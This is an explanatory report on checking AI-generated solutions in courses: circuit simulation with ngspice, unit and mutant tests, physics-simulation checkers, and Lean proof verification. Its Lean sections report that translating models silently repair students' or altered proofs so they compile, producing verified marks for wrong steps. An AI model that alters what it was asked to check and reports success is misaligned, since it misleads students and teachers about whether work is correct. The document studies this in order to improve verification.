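Gemini often answers with a formula, while ngspice produces a list of numbers. In one problem, a switch opens and a capacitor charges from 5 V to 10 V. The correct voltage after t seconds is 10 − 5e^(−12.5t). To compare the two, Gemini writes a short program that evaluates its formula at the times used in the simulation, and a second program checks whether the differences are small.

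Simulations sometimes need time to settle, so if the full comparison fails, the program checks only the last 5 percent of the values. This rule could make it accept a wrong answer. Suppose Gemini gave 10 − 5e^(−25t) for the capacitor, which charges twice as fast as it should. The error would reach 1.25 V early on but would be only about 0.01 V in the last 5 percent of a half-second simulation, so whether the answer passed would depend on the tolerance. In the test, the program correctly sorted all 66 pairs of results into matches and mismatches.

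Some problems give the voltages and ask for the value of a component. For these, Gemini puts its answer into the input file, and the program checks whether the simulation produces the given voltages, much as one checks a root by substituting it back into an equation.

Only 66 of the 83 problems suited the simulator. Nine of the others had no diagram. Four asked for a formula without giving component values, and two didn't specify the type of component. One asked only for a change of notation. The last asked which resistance draws the most power from a circuit. A simulation gives the power for one chosen resistance but cannot show that no other resistance would draw more.

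A simulated result can also have the opposite sign from the expected answer even when the circuit is correct. *AITEE* (2025) describes an earlier tutor that used the PySpice simulator. Most of its results were nearly perfect, but some currents were wrong, apparently because the netlist defined them in the opposite direction from the question.

### Results on the course problems

| Steps in use | Problems solved, of 83 | Share (%) |
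|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 66 | 79.52 |
| + second reading of the sources | 71 | 85.54 |
| + ngspice and a second attempt | 76 | 91.57 |
| + corrections by a person | 81 | 97.59 |

The system solved five more problems with each added step. After the second reading of the sources, none of the remaining errors came from polarity. The researchers added the steps in only one order, so the table doesn't show how much ngspice would have helped without the second reading. A student using the system without an expert would get 91.57 percent accuracy, not 97.59 percent.

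In the first round, Gemini solved 54 of the 66 suitable problems. The simulation disagreed with 11 of the 12 wrong answers and with two of the 54 right ones. In the trust formula, the false acceptance rate f was therefore 1/12, or about 0.08, and the false rejection rate r was 2/54, or about 0.04. Of the 53 answers the system accepted, 52 (98 percent) were right, compared with 82 percent of Gemini's answers before the check. Twelve wrong answers are too few to measure f precisely.

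On a second attempt, Gemini corrected five of the 11 answers the simulator had flagged as wrong, without being told what the errors were.

Two problems remained unsolved even with a person's help. One required solving three simultaneous equations with complex coefficients. Gemini set them up but could not solve them correctly. Computer algebra software solves such equations exactly. In the other problem, Gemini and ngspice used the same misreading of the diagram.

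A solution can contain errors even when its final number matches. Skelic and colleagues had people review GPT-4o's answers and found that about 5 percent contained errors but had passed the automatic check. Chen and colleagues also read their system's solutions, but found no correct answer that rested on faulty steps.

### Hand-drawn diagrams and a second textbook

The researchers redrew the 66 suitable problems by hand in four ways to see whether the system depended on clean diagrams. They also selected 43 new problems from another textbook.

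| Diagrams | Problems | Gemini alone (%) | Full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First textbook, printed | 66 | 69.70 | 96.97 |
| Hand-drawn on white paper | 66 | 71.21 | 90.91 |
| Hand-drawn on lined paper | 66 | 62.12 | 89.39 |
| Hand-drawn in a digital notebook | 66 | 60.61 | 90.91 |
| Hand-drawn with other standard symbols | 66 | 68.18 | 92.42 |
| Second textbook, printed | 43 | 58.14 | 83.72 |

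The figures for the full system include corrections by a person. The improvement is statistically significant in all six rows, though the system also replaced a few correct answers with wrong ones. On lined paper, it solved 22 problems that Gemini alone got wrong and failed on four that Gemini alone got right.

Gemini's own score varies between runs. Going by the errors listed for the first test, it solved 51 of the 66 printed problems, but it solved 46 in the later test shown in the table. A few points of any improvement could be due to chance.

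The second textbook's diagrams have current arrows inside the wires instead of beside them, use more colours and contain slightly more components on average. Gemini's descriptions were fully correct for 97 percent of the first textbook's diagrams but only 72 percent of the second's.

### Time, cost and human work

Across the printed and hand-drawn versions of the 66 problems, the full system averaged about five and a half minutes and 46 cents per problem, compared with a minute and a half and 12 cents for Gemini alone.

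For the 83 course problems, a person had to proofread 12 circuit descriptions and review 22 solutions. Seventeen of these solutions were for the problems that did not suit the simulator, and Gemini had solved all 17 correctly. On the other five, Gemini and ngspice still disagreed.

Hand-drawn diagrams needed more attention. For each set of 66, a person proofread 14 to 16 descriptions and commented on 8 to 12 solutions. Chen and colleagues estimate that each description took two minutes to proofread and each solution took three minutes to comment on, while an expert would need about ten minutes to solve an average problem by hand. At those rates, a set of 66 takes about an hour of human work instead of 11. The researchers based these estimates on their own experience, not a timed study, and the estimates apply to a person who already knows circuit analysis well.

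### How a misread diagram passes the check

Gemini solves the problem and writes the simulator's input file from the same description, so the check is not independent of errors in that description. Suppose a 10 V source feeds a 2 kΩ and a 3 kΩ resistor in series, and the question asks for the voltage across the larger one. The input file needs three lines to describe the circuit:

```
V1 1 0 10
R1 1 2 2k
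R2 2 0 3k
```

Each line gives a component's name, the two points it connects and its value. Point 0 is the ground, where the voltage is zero. For a voltage source, the first point is the positive terminal. The current is 10 V/5 kΩ = 2 mA, so the voltage across the larger resistor is 2 mA × 3 kΩ = 6 V.

If Gemini misreads the polarity, the first line becomes `V1 0 1 10` and the simulator gives −6 V. Gemini solves the same reversed circuit and also gets −6 V, so the results match and the system accepts the wrong answer. Other common checks, such as unit, size and power balance, would also miss the error. The answer has a plausible unit and size, and the source supplies 20 mW while the resistors use 8 and 12 mW.

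The simulator does catch the error if Gemini reads the circuit correctly and loses the minus sign later. Gemini then gives −6 V, the simulator gives 6 V, and the mismatch triggers another attempt.

In one of the 83 course problems, the check missed an error because Gemini and ngspice produced matching results from the same misread circuit. This was much more common with the second textbook, where it accounted for all seven of the system's wrong final answers on 43 problems. Human correction did not help because the system sent a problem to a person only when the two results differed. On the hand-drawn diagrams, 11 of the 24 remaining errors had the same cause.

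Chen and colleagues propose turning Gemini's description back into a diagram that a person can compare with the original. They were still developing the tool for this. A student can also give the simulator a separate reading of the circuit by typing the input file directly from the printed diagram, without looking at the model's description.

Specialized software could also supply the second reading. *SINA* (2026) presents a free program that turns circuit diagrams into netlists with a reported accuracy of 96.67 percent. If such a program and Gemini rarely misread the same detail, their readings would usually differ when either one made a mistake. No one has yet tested this in the Georgia Tech system.

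Cropping the image works for polarity because everything needed is in or next to the symbol, but it is less suited to checking connections, which can run across the whole diagram. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-MLLM*, had GPT-4o zoom in on parts of a diagram before judging whether components were connected. Its accuracy fell from 78 to 68 percent on easy diagrams and from 47 to 44 percent on hard ones. The researchers attribute the drop to crops that cut through wires.

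### Whether newer models still misread diagrams

Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in reading the diagram. In *CircuitSense*, Akbari, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 percent on both identifying components and listing their connections. They concluded that reading was not the main obstacle for the leading models. Gemini solved 70 percent of their open-ended textbook problems but only 19 percent of problems that required deriving an equation for a newly generated circuit. In 100 of its derivations, it identified all the components in 97 but correctly worked out the impedance at the output (the equivalent of resistance for alternating current) in only eight.

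The same model misread 12 of the 43 diagrams from the second textbook in the Georgia Tech study. The two tests used different standards and different pictures. Chen and colleagues counted a description as wrong if it contained even a minor inconsistency. Akbari and colleagues took some of their pictures from a program that draws circuits on a regular grid, which may make the connections easier to follow. A perfect score on such pictures does not show that a model can read diagrams in every textbook's style.

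Tests of later models still found many errors in reading circuit diagrams. In the study by Deng and colleagues, GPT-5.1 named a component's type correctly 96 percent of the time but judged connections correctly only 61 percent of the time. When asked to list everything connected to a given component, it got the list exactly right in 30 percent of cases. The diagrams included analog and digital designs, and many were probably more complicated than homework circuits.

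*VLM-CAD* (2026) reports similar problems on 122 visually noisy diagrams. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and two other models reproduced the connections less accurately than Image2Net, a specialized program. Common errors included treating two crossing wires as connected and miscounting transistors in parallel. A model can recognize what a circuit is for even when it gets the wiring wrong. Gemini 3 Flash Preview identified the type of circuit correctly 96 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for Image2Net.

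Yang and colleagues tested the newest models in these studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a successor to the model in the Georgia Tech system, solved 82.3 percent of their textbook problems, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini solved 87.7 percent of the problems that needed a routine series of steps, but only 75.3 percent of those that needed just a short derivation. Its errors on the short problems may be due to misread diagrams, faulty reference answers or strict marking, but not to long calculations.

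Yang and colleagues marked only the final answers, so their test doesn't reveal how many errors came from misreading the diagram. Models from late 2025 still had trouble reading diagrams. The evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro is indirect, and none of these tests included the GPT-6 models.

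## Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

The input files that Gemini wrote for ngspice were small programs, and a file with a reversed source ran without errors, just as a correct one did. An error-free run shows only that the computer can carry out the instructions. To find out whether the instructions are correct, a checker has to compare the program or its output with something else.

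### How tests check a program

A typical homework checker works in three stages:

1. It compiles the program, which means translating it into a form the computer can run. This exposes mistakes in the grammar of the code.
2. It runs the program on chosen inputs, with a time limit in case the program never stops.
3. It compares each output with the expected one, which comes from the teacher or from a reference solution.

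Programmers call tests of a single function unit tests. Suppose an exercise asks for the second-largest value in a list and says that repeated values count once. A model writes this Python function, which sorts the list and returns the second entry from the end:

```
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

| Input | Correct answer | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 9, 2] | 4 | 4 |
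| [10, 40, 30, 20] | 30 | 30 |
| [−5, −1] | −5 | −5 |
| [7, 7, 3] | 3 | 7 |

The program passes the first three tests. It would also pass a thousand more that used lists without repeats, because it gives a wrong answer only when the largest value occurs more than once.

Random inputs may also miss the error. In a list of five whole numbers drawn from 1 to 100, the largest value is repeated about 2.5 percent of the time, so there is about an 8 percent chance that 100 such lists all miss it. If the numbers range up to a million, only about one list in 400,000 reveals the error.

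### What more tests found in HumanEval

The 80-fold expansion of HumanEval's tests that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from Liu, Xia and colleagues' *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023). Their system, EvalPlus, raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764.1 across the 164 Python exercises. ChatGPT generated about 30 difficult inputs from each reference solution. A program then made many variants of these, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran the reference solution and the model's program on every input and compared the outputs.

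GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4 percent on the original tests to 76.2 percent on the larger set. That is a drop from 145 programs to 125, so the original tests accepted 20 wrong programs. GPT-4 wrote 39 wrong programs in total, so the original tests' false acceptance rate f was about 0.5 (20 of 39). For ChatGPT, f was 0.27 (16 of 60). These figures assume that the larger set caught every wrong program and rejected no correct ones.

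One of ChatGPT's wrong programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in increasing order. It sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which in Python has no guaranteed order. The small sets in the original tests happened to come out sorted. The mistake appeared when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of the reference solutions, or 11 percent. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One solution rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests revealed the error.

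### How many tests are enough

A teacher can estimate what a set of tests misses by planting errors in a correct program and counting how many the tests catch. Programmers call the altered programs mutants. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes a system for an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois that uses mutants to decide how many tests to run.

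The teacher supplies only a description and a reference solution. The system generates random inputs and makes mutants, which are copies of the solution with small changes, such as < replaced with <=. It adds inputs until every mutant has given a wrong result at least once. For an exercise on checking whether three numbers are strictly increasing, it made nine mutants and needed 21 inputs to get a wrong result from each.

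If some mutants survive, the teacher has to step in. For example, one exercise asks whether a number is 88 or 888. Random inputs would almost never include those two values, so the teacher adds them by hand.

In spring 2024 the system received 851,192 homework and practice submissions. Challen and Nordick have never had to drop a quiz question because of inaccurate marking, but they point out that students complain loudly about false rejections and tend not to report false acceptances. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence about f.

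Tests that catch every mutant can still miss student or model errors, since a wrong program may be based on a different idea from the reference solution. The share of lines that the tests execute is an even weaker guide. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports carefully built tests that executed 96.7 percent of the lines on average but caught only 86.1 percent of the mutants, though some of the surviving mutants were harmless changes that no test could detect.

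### Recent measurements of false acceptance

Researchers have measured false acceptance more thoroughly in professional and competitive programming than in courses. *GameEngineBench* (2026) tested programs that AI agents wrote for a networked game engine. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42.4 percent) failed at least one test of a full game session. This percentage is the share of accepted programs that were wrong, not f.

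Programming contests also accept some wrong programs, even though their organizers write tests to catch mistakes. *Codehacks* (2025) cites an earlier study that ran extra random tests on 541,552 accepted programs and found that 43.1 percent of the 939 problems had at least one accepted program that was wrong.

*CodeContests+* (2025) runs each set of tests on 100 correct and 100 incorrect programs per problem, which directly measures how often the tests reject correct programs and how often they accept incorrect ones. Overall accuracy improved as the number of tests increased fivefold. The method would also suit a course with an archive of old submissions.

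Some coursework has no fixed output to test. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) gives the example of a machine learning assignment in which students remove one input from a model, retrain it and interpret the change in error. Several choices of input are defensible, so an interpretation that is correct for one student's model can be wrong for another's.

Rahe and Maalej (2025) report in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* that most in-person exercises in a first-semester course at the University of Hamburg had no automatic tests. Tutors read the code and asked students to demonstrate particular behaviours.

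### Tests written by language models

Students often ask a model to check their code. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) classified a sample of students' requests in a Python course at Kyushu University in Japan. Requests to verify code made up 8 percent of the sample in 2023, 52 percent in 2024 and 23 percent in 2025.

A model can write tests, but it has to work out the expected outputs itself. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) examined AI-generated tests that were meant to expose errors in students' programs. For 66 percent of the tests, the student's program failed and the reference solution passed, as intended. Both programs failed another 24 percent, and 10 percent found no difference. A student without the reference solution could not tell the tests that worked as intended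 from those that both programs failed.

Generated tests can also reject correct solutions by using inputs that the exercise rules out. In *Automating Autograding* (2024), models wrote tests that accepted most correct solutions to introductory exercises, but four tests used such inputs. On one exercise, only about 12 percent of the solutions passed because of two such tests.

Tests written from a finished program can also treat its faults as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote tests for code from three software projects with deliberately planted faults. The tests required the faulty behaviour 3.5 to 6.5 times as often as they revealed the fault. For the second-largest exercise, a test that required the faulty behaviour would expect 7 from [7, 7, 3]. Regression tests are meant to preserve what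 a program already does, so asking a model directly to look for errors might give better results. A student can reduce the risk by asking for tests based only on the exercise text, before showing the model any code.

### Proving a program correct

Formal verification covers every permitted input instead of a sample. Someone writes down a condition the output must satisfy, and software tries to prove that the program always satisfies it. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, does for programs roughly what Lean does for mathematical proofs.

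For the second-largest exercise, the condition has three parts: the result is in the list, the list contains a larger value, and all larger values are equal to one another. The program that returns 7 for [7, 7, 3] violates the second part, so it cannot be proved correct. A program may still be correct if the verifier finds no proof, because programmers often have to add intermediate statements, such as what remains true each time a loop repeats.

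The proof shows only that the program meets the stated condition. If the teacher had asked for "the second entry from the end of the sorted list", the wrong program would pass for every input.

Liu and colleagues considered formal verification ideal, but in 2023 they judged a verifier for arbitrary exercises infeasible, so they used tests. They suggested adding Dafny where possible.

### Simulations of the wrong physics

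In engineering and physics courses, programs often simulate physical systems. The output is a field of temperatures, pressures or displacements, with no simple expected value to check it against. Song, Liu and colleagues, in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, measured how often such programs run but solve the wrong problem. They posted the study in May 2026 and later added newer models.

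The MooseBench test set contains 220 simulation requests with input files written by experts. The requests cover heat conduction, elasticity, flow through porous materials and other subjects. AI models wrote input files for MOOSE, a free program that numerically solves the equations for such systems.

| Model | Files that ran, of 220 | Files that ran but violated the reference | Share of running files (%) |
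|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 | 68 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 | 30 |

The first three models worked from the request alone. The GPT-6 models first wrote down the physics they would simulate, but still made the errors. A file counted as running if it started to solve the equations, even if it failed later. Of the first three models' files that ran to the end, a similar share had violations, 39 to 56 percent.

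These results may overstate the errors in ordinary use. The researchers switched off the reasoning mode of the OpenAI models and gave each model one attempt. The tasks also required knowledge of a specialized file format.

Song and colleagues illustrate the problem with five simulations of a substance spreading around a hole. One makes the edge of the hole absorb the substance instead of blocking it. The others leave out a source, use the same diffusion rate everywhere, compute the final state instead of the change over time, or start from the wrong state. All five run to completion and produce plausible pictures.

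### Reading the equation from the file

A MOOSE file lists the terms of the equation one by one, so a program can read off the problem without solving it. For example, the pressure p of a fluid flowing steadily through porous rock satisfies

−∇ · ((K/μ)∇p) = 0

where K measures how easily the rock lets fluid through and μ is the fluid's viscosity. In the file, one entry stands for the left side of the equation, another gives K/μ as 10⁻⁹, and two more fix the pressure at the left and right edges.

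The researchers' checker works as follows:

1. It looks up each entry in a table that lists which term of an equation or which boundary condition the entry represents.
2. It finds the numerical values that belong to each term.
3. It puts the result into a standard form, so that the order of the entries, the names of variables and harmless ways of splitting a term make no difference.
4. It pairs each term and condition with its counterpart in the expert's version.
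5. It marks each item as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An entry that is not in the table never counts as satisfied.

If a model wrote 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁹, the checker would report a wrong coefficient. Comparing the computed pressures would miss this error, because the pressure does not depend on K/μ when the pressures at both ends are fixed and the rock is the same throughout, but the flow would be ten times too large.

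To test the checker, Song and colleagues rewrote the expert files in 962 ways that left the physics unchanged, and it accepted every rewrite. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics. The checker flagged 1,286 of them and accepted none. For the other 27, it either left the changed item unresolved or could not reconstruct an equation.

Models' own errors are a harder test for the checker than planted ones. The researchers ran files for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the experts'. Of the 63 files with a violation, 56 gave solutions that differed from the experts' by more than 1 percent, as did six of the 48 files that passed every check. Two of those six differed by about 100 percent. They contained the right equations, but both they and the expert files divided space too coarsely to resolve a thin layer in the solution. The checker does not examine how finely a file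 divides space.

The checker can also raise a false alarm. In one case, a model turned an elasticity problem into an equivalent diffusion problem that the checker did not recognize. The experts' files can contain errors too, and one revision corrected 38 terms in 34 of them.

### When the specification is also wrong

A student has no expert file to compare with, so Song and colleagues tried having the checker compare each model's file against that model's own interpretation of the request. The model then received a list of the differences and revised its file once.

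For GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna, a list of differences between the model's file and its own reading of the request worked less well than telling the model to review its work. GPT-5.4 mini's file got worse in 35 cases. In 28 of them, the model had removed a listed difference and introduced new errors because its reading of the request was wrong. The list helped GPT-6 Sol. When the list was based on the expert's specification instead, it worked better than self-review for all four models.

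The circuit system had the same weakness, because Gemini wrote both the solution and the simulator's file from the same description. For a simulation, a student can write down the equation, boundary conditions and constants from the assignment before looking at the model's file, then check each item against the file.

### Recomputing course pages without seeing the answers

Teachers who publish AI-written simulations can have someone else recompute the results. In *Integrating Slides, Mathematics, and Simulation in One Page*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2026) used AI to turn slides, notes and MATLAB programs from six engineering courses into interactive web pages. The pages covered 18 tasks, such as a circuit's response to a switch or the speed control of a motor.

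The developer first compared the simulations with exact solutions where they existed, then recomputed the results in Python. The second check could reveal a mistake in the pages' JavaScript code, but it could not rule out an error shared by both programs, because a developer who has misunderstood a formula is likely to program it wrongly both times.

A colleague who had not worked on the pages then ran a second recomputation in MATLAB on a separate computer, mostly with MATLAB's own solvers. The colleague reviewed the programs before running them, which could have revealed a misunderstanding. The colleague had not seen the values on the pages, so could not adjust the calculation to match them. A script compared the results by a rule fixed in advance. All 31 quantities agreed, differing by at most 0.22 percent.

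The second check was not fully independent because the developer had prepared the MATLAB programs. The developer had already run them and obtained the same values to twelve digits, so the colleague's run added no new numerical evidence. It did add a second reader and protection against adjusted or misreported results. In a stronger check, the colleague would write the programs from the problem statements alone.

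One check tested the solver without relying on a reference value. In theory, halving the time step of the method used for a differential equation should divide the error by about 2⁴ = 16. The measured factors were 16.3 and 16.2. A programming mistake in the method would usually change this factor, but solving the wrong equation with the same method would still give about 16.

The Python and MATLAB comparisons covered only eight of the 18 tasks and used the pages' default settings. Dao and colleagues also tried extreme values and 40 random combinations of settings per page, but later found a defect that these tests had missed. One page divided an error by a voltage that could be close to zero, so it could report a failure when the simulation was correct.

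## Checking proofs with Lean in a linear algebra course

Tests and simulations check a limited number of cases, but a linear algebra exercise often asks for a proof that covers every matrix of every size. Lean can check such a proof once someone has written it in Lean's formal language. Its checking program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from the definitions, the stated assumptions and results it has already accepted. Most of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof, so even an unreliable language model can safely search for one.

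The guarantee applies to the theorem as written in Lean, but the kernel cannot check whether that theorem is the one in the exercise. Formalization means translating a statement or proof from ordinary mathematical language into a language such as Lean. A formalization is faithful if it means the same as the original, and a person or another tool has to check that it does.

### One theorem and two misleading versions

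In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) illustrate the problem with the extreme value theorem, which states that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded. A faithful version in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem evt {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ}
    (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
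    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

The first three lines are the assumptions that K is compact, K is not empty, and f is continuous on K. The last line is the conclusion that K contains a point x such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.

Without the assumption `hne`, the theorem is false because the empty set is compact but contains no x. The shortened version still compiles in Lean because it is a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. A checker that used it would reject every correct proof of the extreme value theorem. This mistake is easy to make because a word-for-word translation of the English sentence leaves out the unstated condition that the set must be non-empty.

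The other misleading version keeps all the assumptions but swaps the two halves of the conclusion:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now x may depend on y. The statement is true of any function, continuous or not, because one can always choose x = y. Lean accepts a one-line proof of it that has nothing to do with maximums. This version is more dangerous than the false one because a checker that used it could accept a worthless proof.

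### How LeanSide checks a proof

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets students use Lean without learning it. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, offered it in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course, with 14 exercises over 13 weeks. In one exercise, students had to show that eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal if their eigenvalues differ. LeanSide checks students' proofs, but a checker for a model's proofs would need the same parts, because models also write in ordinary language.

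The system works in five steps, with language models doing the work in each:

1. **Parse.** A model reads the typed or handwritten proof, works out what vague references point to, and splits the text into its smallest claims. It separates claims that need a proof from declarations, such as introducing a variable or repeating a given fact.
2. **Translate.** A model turns each claim into a lemma, which is a small theorem of its own. The lemma's assumptions are those of the exercise plus the student's earlier declarations. In place of a proof it has the word `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean check the form of a statement that has no proof yet.
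3. **Prove.** A model tries to replace each `sorry` with a real proof. If the result doesn't compile, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
4. **Assemble.** If every lemma has a proof, a model tries to combine the lemmas into a proof of the whole exercise.
5. **Translate back.** A model puts each lemma and any error message into ordinary language. It doesn't see the student's text, so the student can compare the two.

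Suppose the exercise is to show that A = QᵀQ is positive semidefinite, which means that A is symmetric and xᵀAx ≥ 0 for every vector x. A student writes that xᵀAx = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖Qx‖², which is never negative. The translation step could produce two true lemmas, one for the equation and one for the inequality. The proof is still incomplete because the student hasn't shown that A is symmetric.

The model in step 4 might fill such a gap by itself. LeanSide therefore counts how many results from the exercise's marking scheme the assembled proof uses. If it uses more than two, LeanSide marks the student's proof as incomplete and offers hints. This threshold is a teaching decision, since Lean accepts the assembled proof either way.

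Students would not wait long for a verdict, so the researchers used fast models with weaker reasoning. To compensate, they gave the models a library of small lemmas. Some matched items in the marking scheme, and others covered details that students may skip but the models could not reliably prove. They tested the library on proofs that had received full marks in earlier exams.

In step 3, the model writes its own proof of each lemma, so Lean confirms that the student's claim is true, but not that the student's reason for it is right. One participant discovered from the comments in the Lean code that a step had passed only because both sides of the equation were zero. For another participant, the model proved a step using the conclusion of the exercise, which made the argument circular.

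### What LeanSide got right and wrong

Guo and colleagues analysed individual two-hour sessions with 23 participants, who could use notes and web searches but no AI tools. The participants submitted 137 proofs. Two researchers who knew the course judged each proof and its Lean translation, and the instructor settled disagreements.

Of the 137 proofs, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained an error, and 24 were incomplete but otherwise correct. LeanSide flagged an error in 11 of the 56 correct proofs and marked another four as incomplete. Its false rejection rate for whole proofs was therefore 15 out of 56, or 27 percent.

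| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 1,038 | 117 |
| Unfaithful translation | 18 | 22 |
| Faithful translation but wrong verdict | 40 | 1 |

LeanSide wrongly rejected only about 4 percent of the correct steps it had translated faithfully. But a proof had about eight steps on average, and one wrongly rejected step is enough to make a correct proof fail the check. Some of the wrongly rejected steps belonged to an unusual line of argument that the lemma library did not cover. In others, the student had left out something readers take for granted. For example, a student might write P = UΣVᵀ without stating that U, Σ and V are matrices, and LeanSide could then treat them as ordinary numbers.

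The only false acceptance in the table came from the parsing step. The model labelled a wrong claim as a repetition of a known fact, and LeanSide does not check claims with that label.

The false acceptance rate may be much higher if it includes unfaithful translations. These affected 2 percent of the correct steps but 19 percent of the wrong ones, and LeanSide sometimes proved the altered claim and marked the step as verified. Depending on how often this happened, its false acceptance rate for single steps was between about 1 percent (1 of 117) and 20 percent (23 of 117).

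About 60 percent of the revisions students made in response to feedback led to progress. The figure is approximate because the paper's total is 87 revisions, but its three categories add up to 88. One student had set a matrix equal to a sum of squares, and reconsidered after reading that a matrix and a single number cannot be equal.

Other messages were less helpful. The experts found that 61 of 97 error messages about single steps described the mistake as a human collaborator would. Lean often fails on a small technical detail inside a step, while the student's real mistake is in the overall idea. When a proof had no wrong steps but did not reach the conclusion, only 3 of 13 error messages were understandable, compared with 11 of 13 hints drawn from the marking scheme.

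### How the compiler loop repairs an error

The most common kind of unfaithful translation, with 12 cases, began with a small slip by the student. For example, a student might write QQ instead of QᵀQ when Q is a 3×2 matrix. The product QQ is undefined because the sizes don't match. Lean checks sizes when it compiles a statement, so a faithful translation cannot compile.

The translating model then receives the error message and tries again. The easiest way to make the statement compile is to add the missing transpose. The corrected claim is true and can be proved, so the student sees a green mark next to a wrong step. The researchers had told the model to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but the loop accepted only statements that compiled.

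In the last step of LeanSide, students see the repaired claim next to their own and can spot what they left out, such as a forgotten transpose. Students recognized 83 percent of the unfaithful translations, and in 11 revisions they found a mistake of their own this way. They missed three unfaithful claims, and each led to an unproductive revision. Students mostly looked at the steps with error messages and paid less attention to the steps marked green. LeanSide now requires them to confirm every translated step before they submit an assignment.

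Models also correct errors that would compile if translated faithfully. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) changed a single number or symbol in correct proofs and asked seven systems to translate them into Lean. When "Rewrite 4 as 2²" was changed to "Rewrite 4 as 5²", one system still wrote 4 = 2².

Five of the seven systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were general models or models trained to find proofs. On average, they kept the change in only 6 percent of the translations where the changed item could be identified. The other two systems were built for translating proofs. ProofBridge kept the change in 42 percent of such translations, and ProofFlow in 26 percent. When Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for a step, most systems added one.

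The prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which may have encouraged the repairs. Still, a system that repairs a proof cannot expose the errors in it. A Lean proof produced this way shows that the theorem is true, which a student may already know from the exercise, but not that the submitted proof is correct.

### The earlier system, LeanTutor

LeanSide grew out of a prototype by some of the same Berkeley researchers. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 371 short proofs about the natural numbers, based on an online game that teaches Lean. Of these, 225 were correct, and the researchers made the other 146 incorrect by deleting one of the last three steps at random.

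LeanTutor translated each step of a student's proof into a Lean command and compiled the proof after each one. It stopped at the first error and attributed it to the student, although the translation could equally have caused it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

With GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, 33 percent of the commands were correct. Giving the model a reference proof from the course staff raised this to 57 percent, even though the student's proof might use a different approach. But every command in a proof has to be right, and LeanTutor translated only 18 percent of the correct proofs without a mistake. Translating the whole proof at once raised this to 27 percent but lowered the share of incorrect proofs translated without a mistake from 30 to 22 percent.

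LeanSide first writes down what the student claims and only then looks for a proof, whereas LeanTutor combined these two steps. The proof search therefore cannot change the claim. The repairs described above happened during the first step.

### Checking solutions that a model wrote

A user can ask a model to write in a form that suits Lean, which a teacher can't make students do. The system in *Pipeline for Verifying LLM-Generated Mathematical Solutions* (Sazonova, Shmelkin and colleagues, 2026) does this by prompting the solving model to write its solution as a chain of small lemmas. Each lemma must have a single conclusion and may use only the problem's assumptions, earlier lemmas and simple facts.

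A script checks this structure and picks out the simple facts. A second model translates the facts into Lean, and a third tries to prove them. The system then does the same with the lemmas, and a script checks that the translation hasn't lost or replaced any important information. Finally, the system tries to link the lemmas into one proof. All three models were small, with about 8 billion parameters or fewer.

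Sazonova and colleagues tested the system on 150 problems from MATH-500, leaving out most of those that were nearly impossible to formalize or prove. Of the solutions it accepted, 98.4 percent were correct and well explained. But it accepted only 60.9 percent of the solutions that should have passed, a false rejection rate of about 39 percent. Together with its overall accuracy of 84.7 percent, these figures imply a false acceptance rate of about 0.6 percent.

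In an earlier comparison, the researchers collected 200 solutions to easy problems. Fifty were correct and well explained. The other 150 contained mistakes, lacked an adequate explanation or answered a different problem. The researchers had deliberately created 90 of these, for example by adding small false statements to solutions that were almost correct.

| Checker | Accepted, of 50 good solutions | Accepted, of 150 bad solutions |
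|---|---|---|
| Qwen, asked for its verdict | 50 | 85 |
| Lean system, automatic | 43 | 0 |
| Lean system, with a user's help | 50 | 0 |

Only 37 percent of the solutions that Qwen accepted were good, compared with all of those the Lean system accepted. Qwen is a weak model by current standards, so the table does not show how well a leading model would judge the same solutions.

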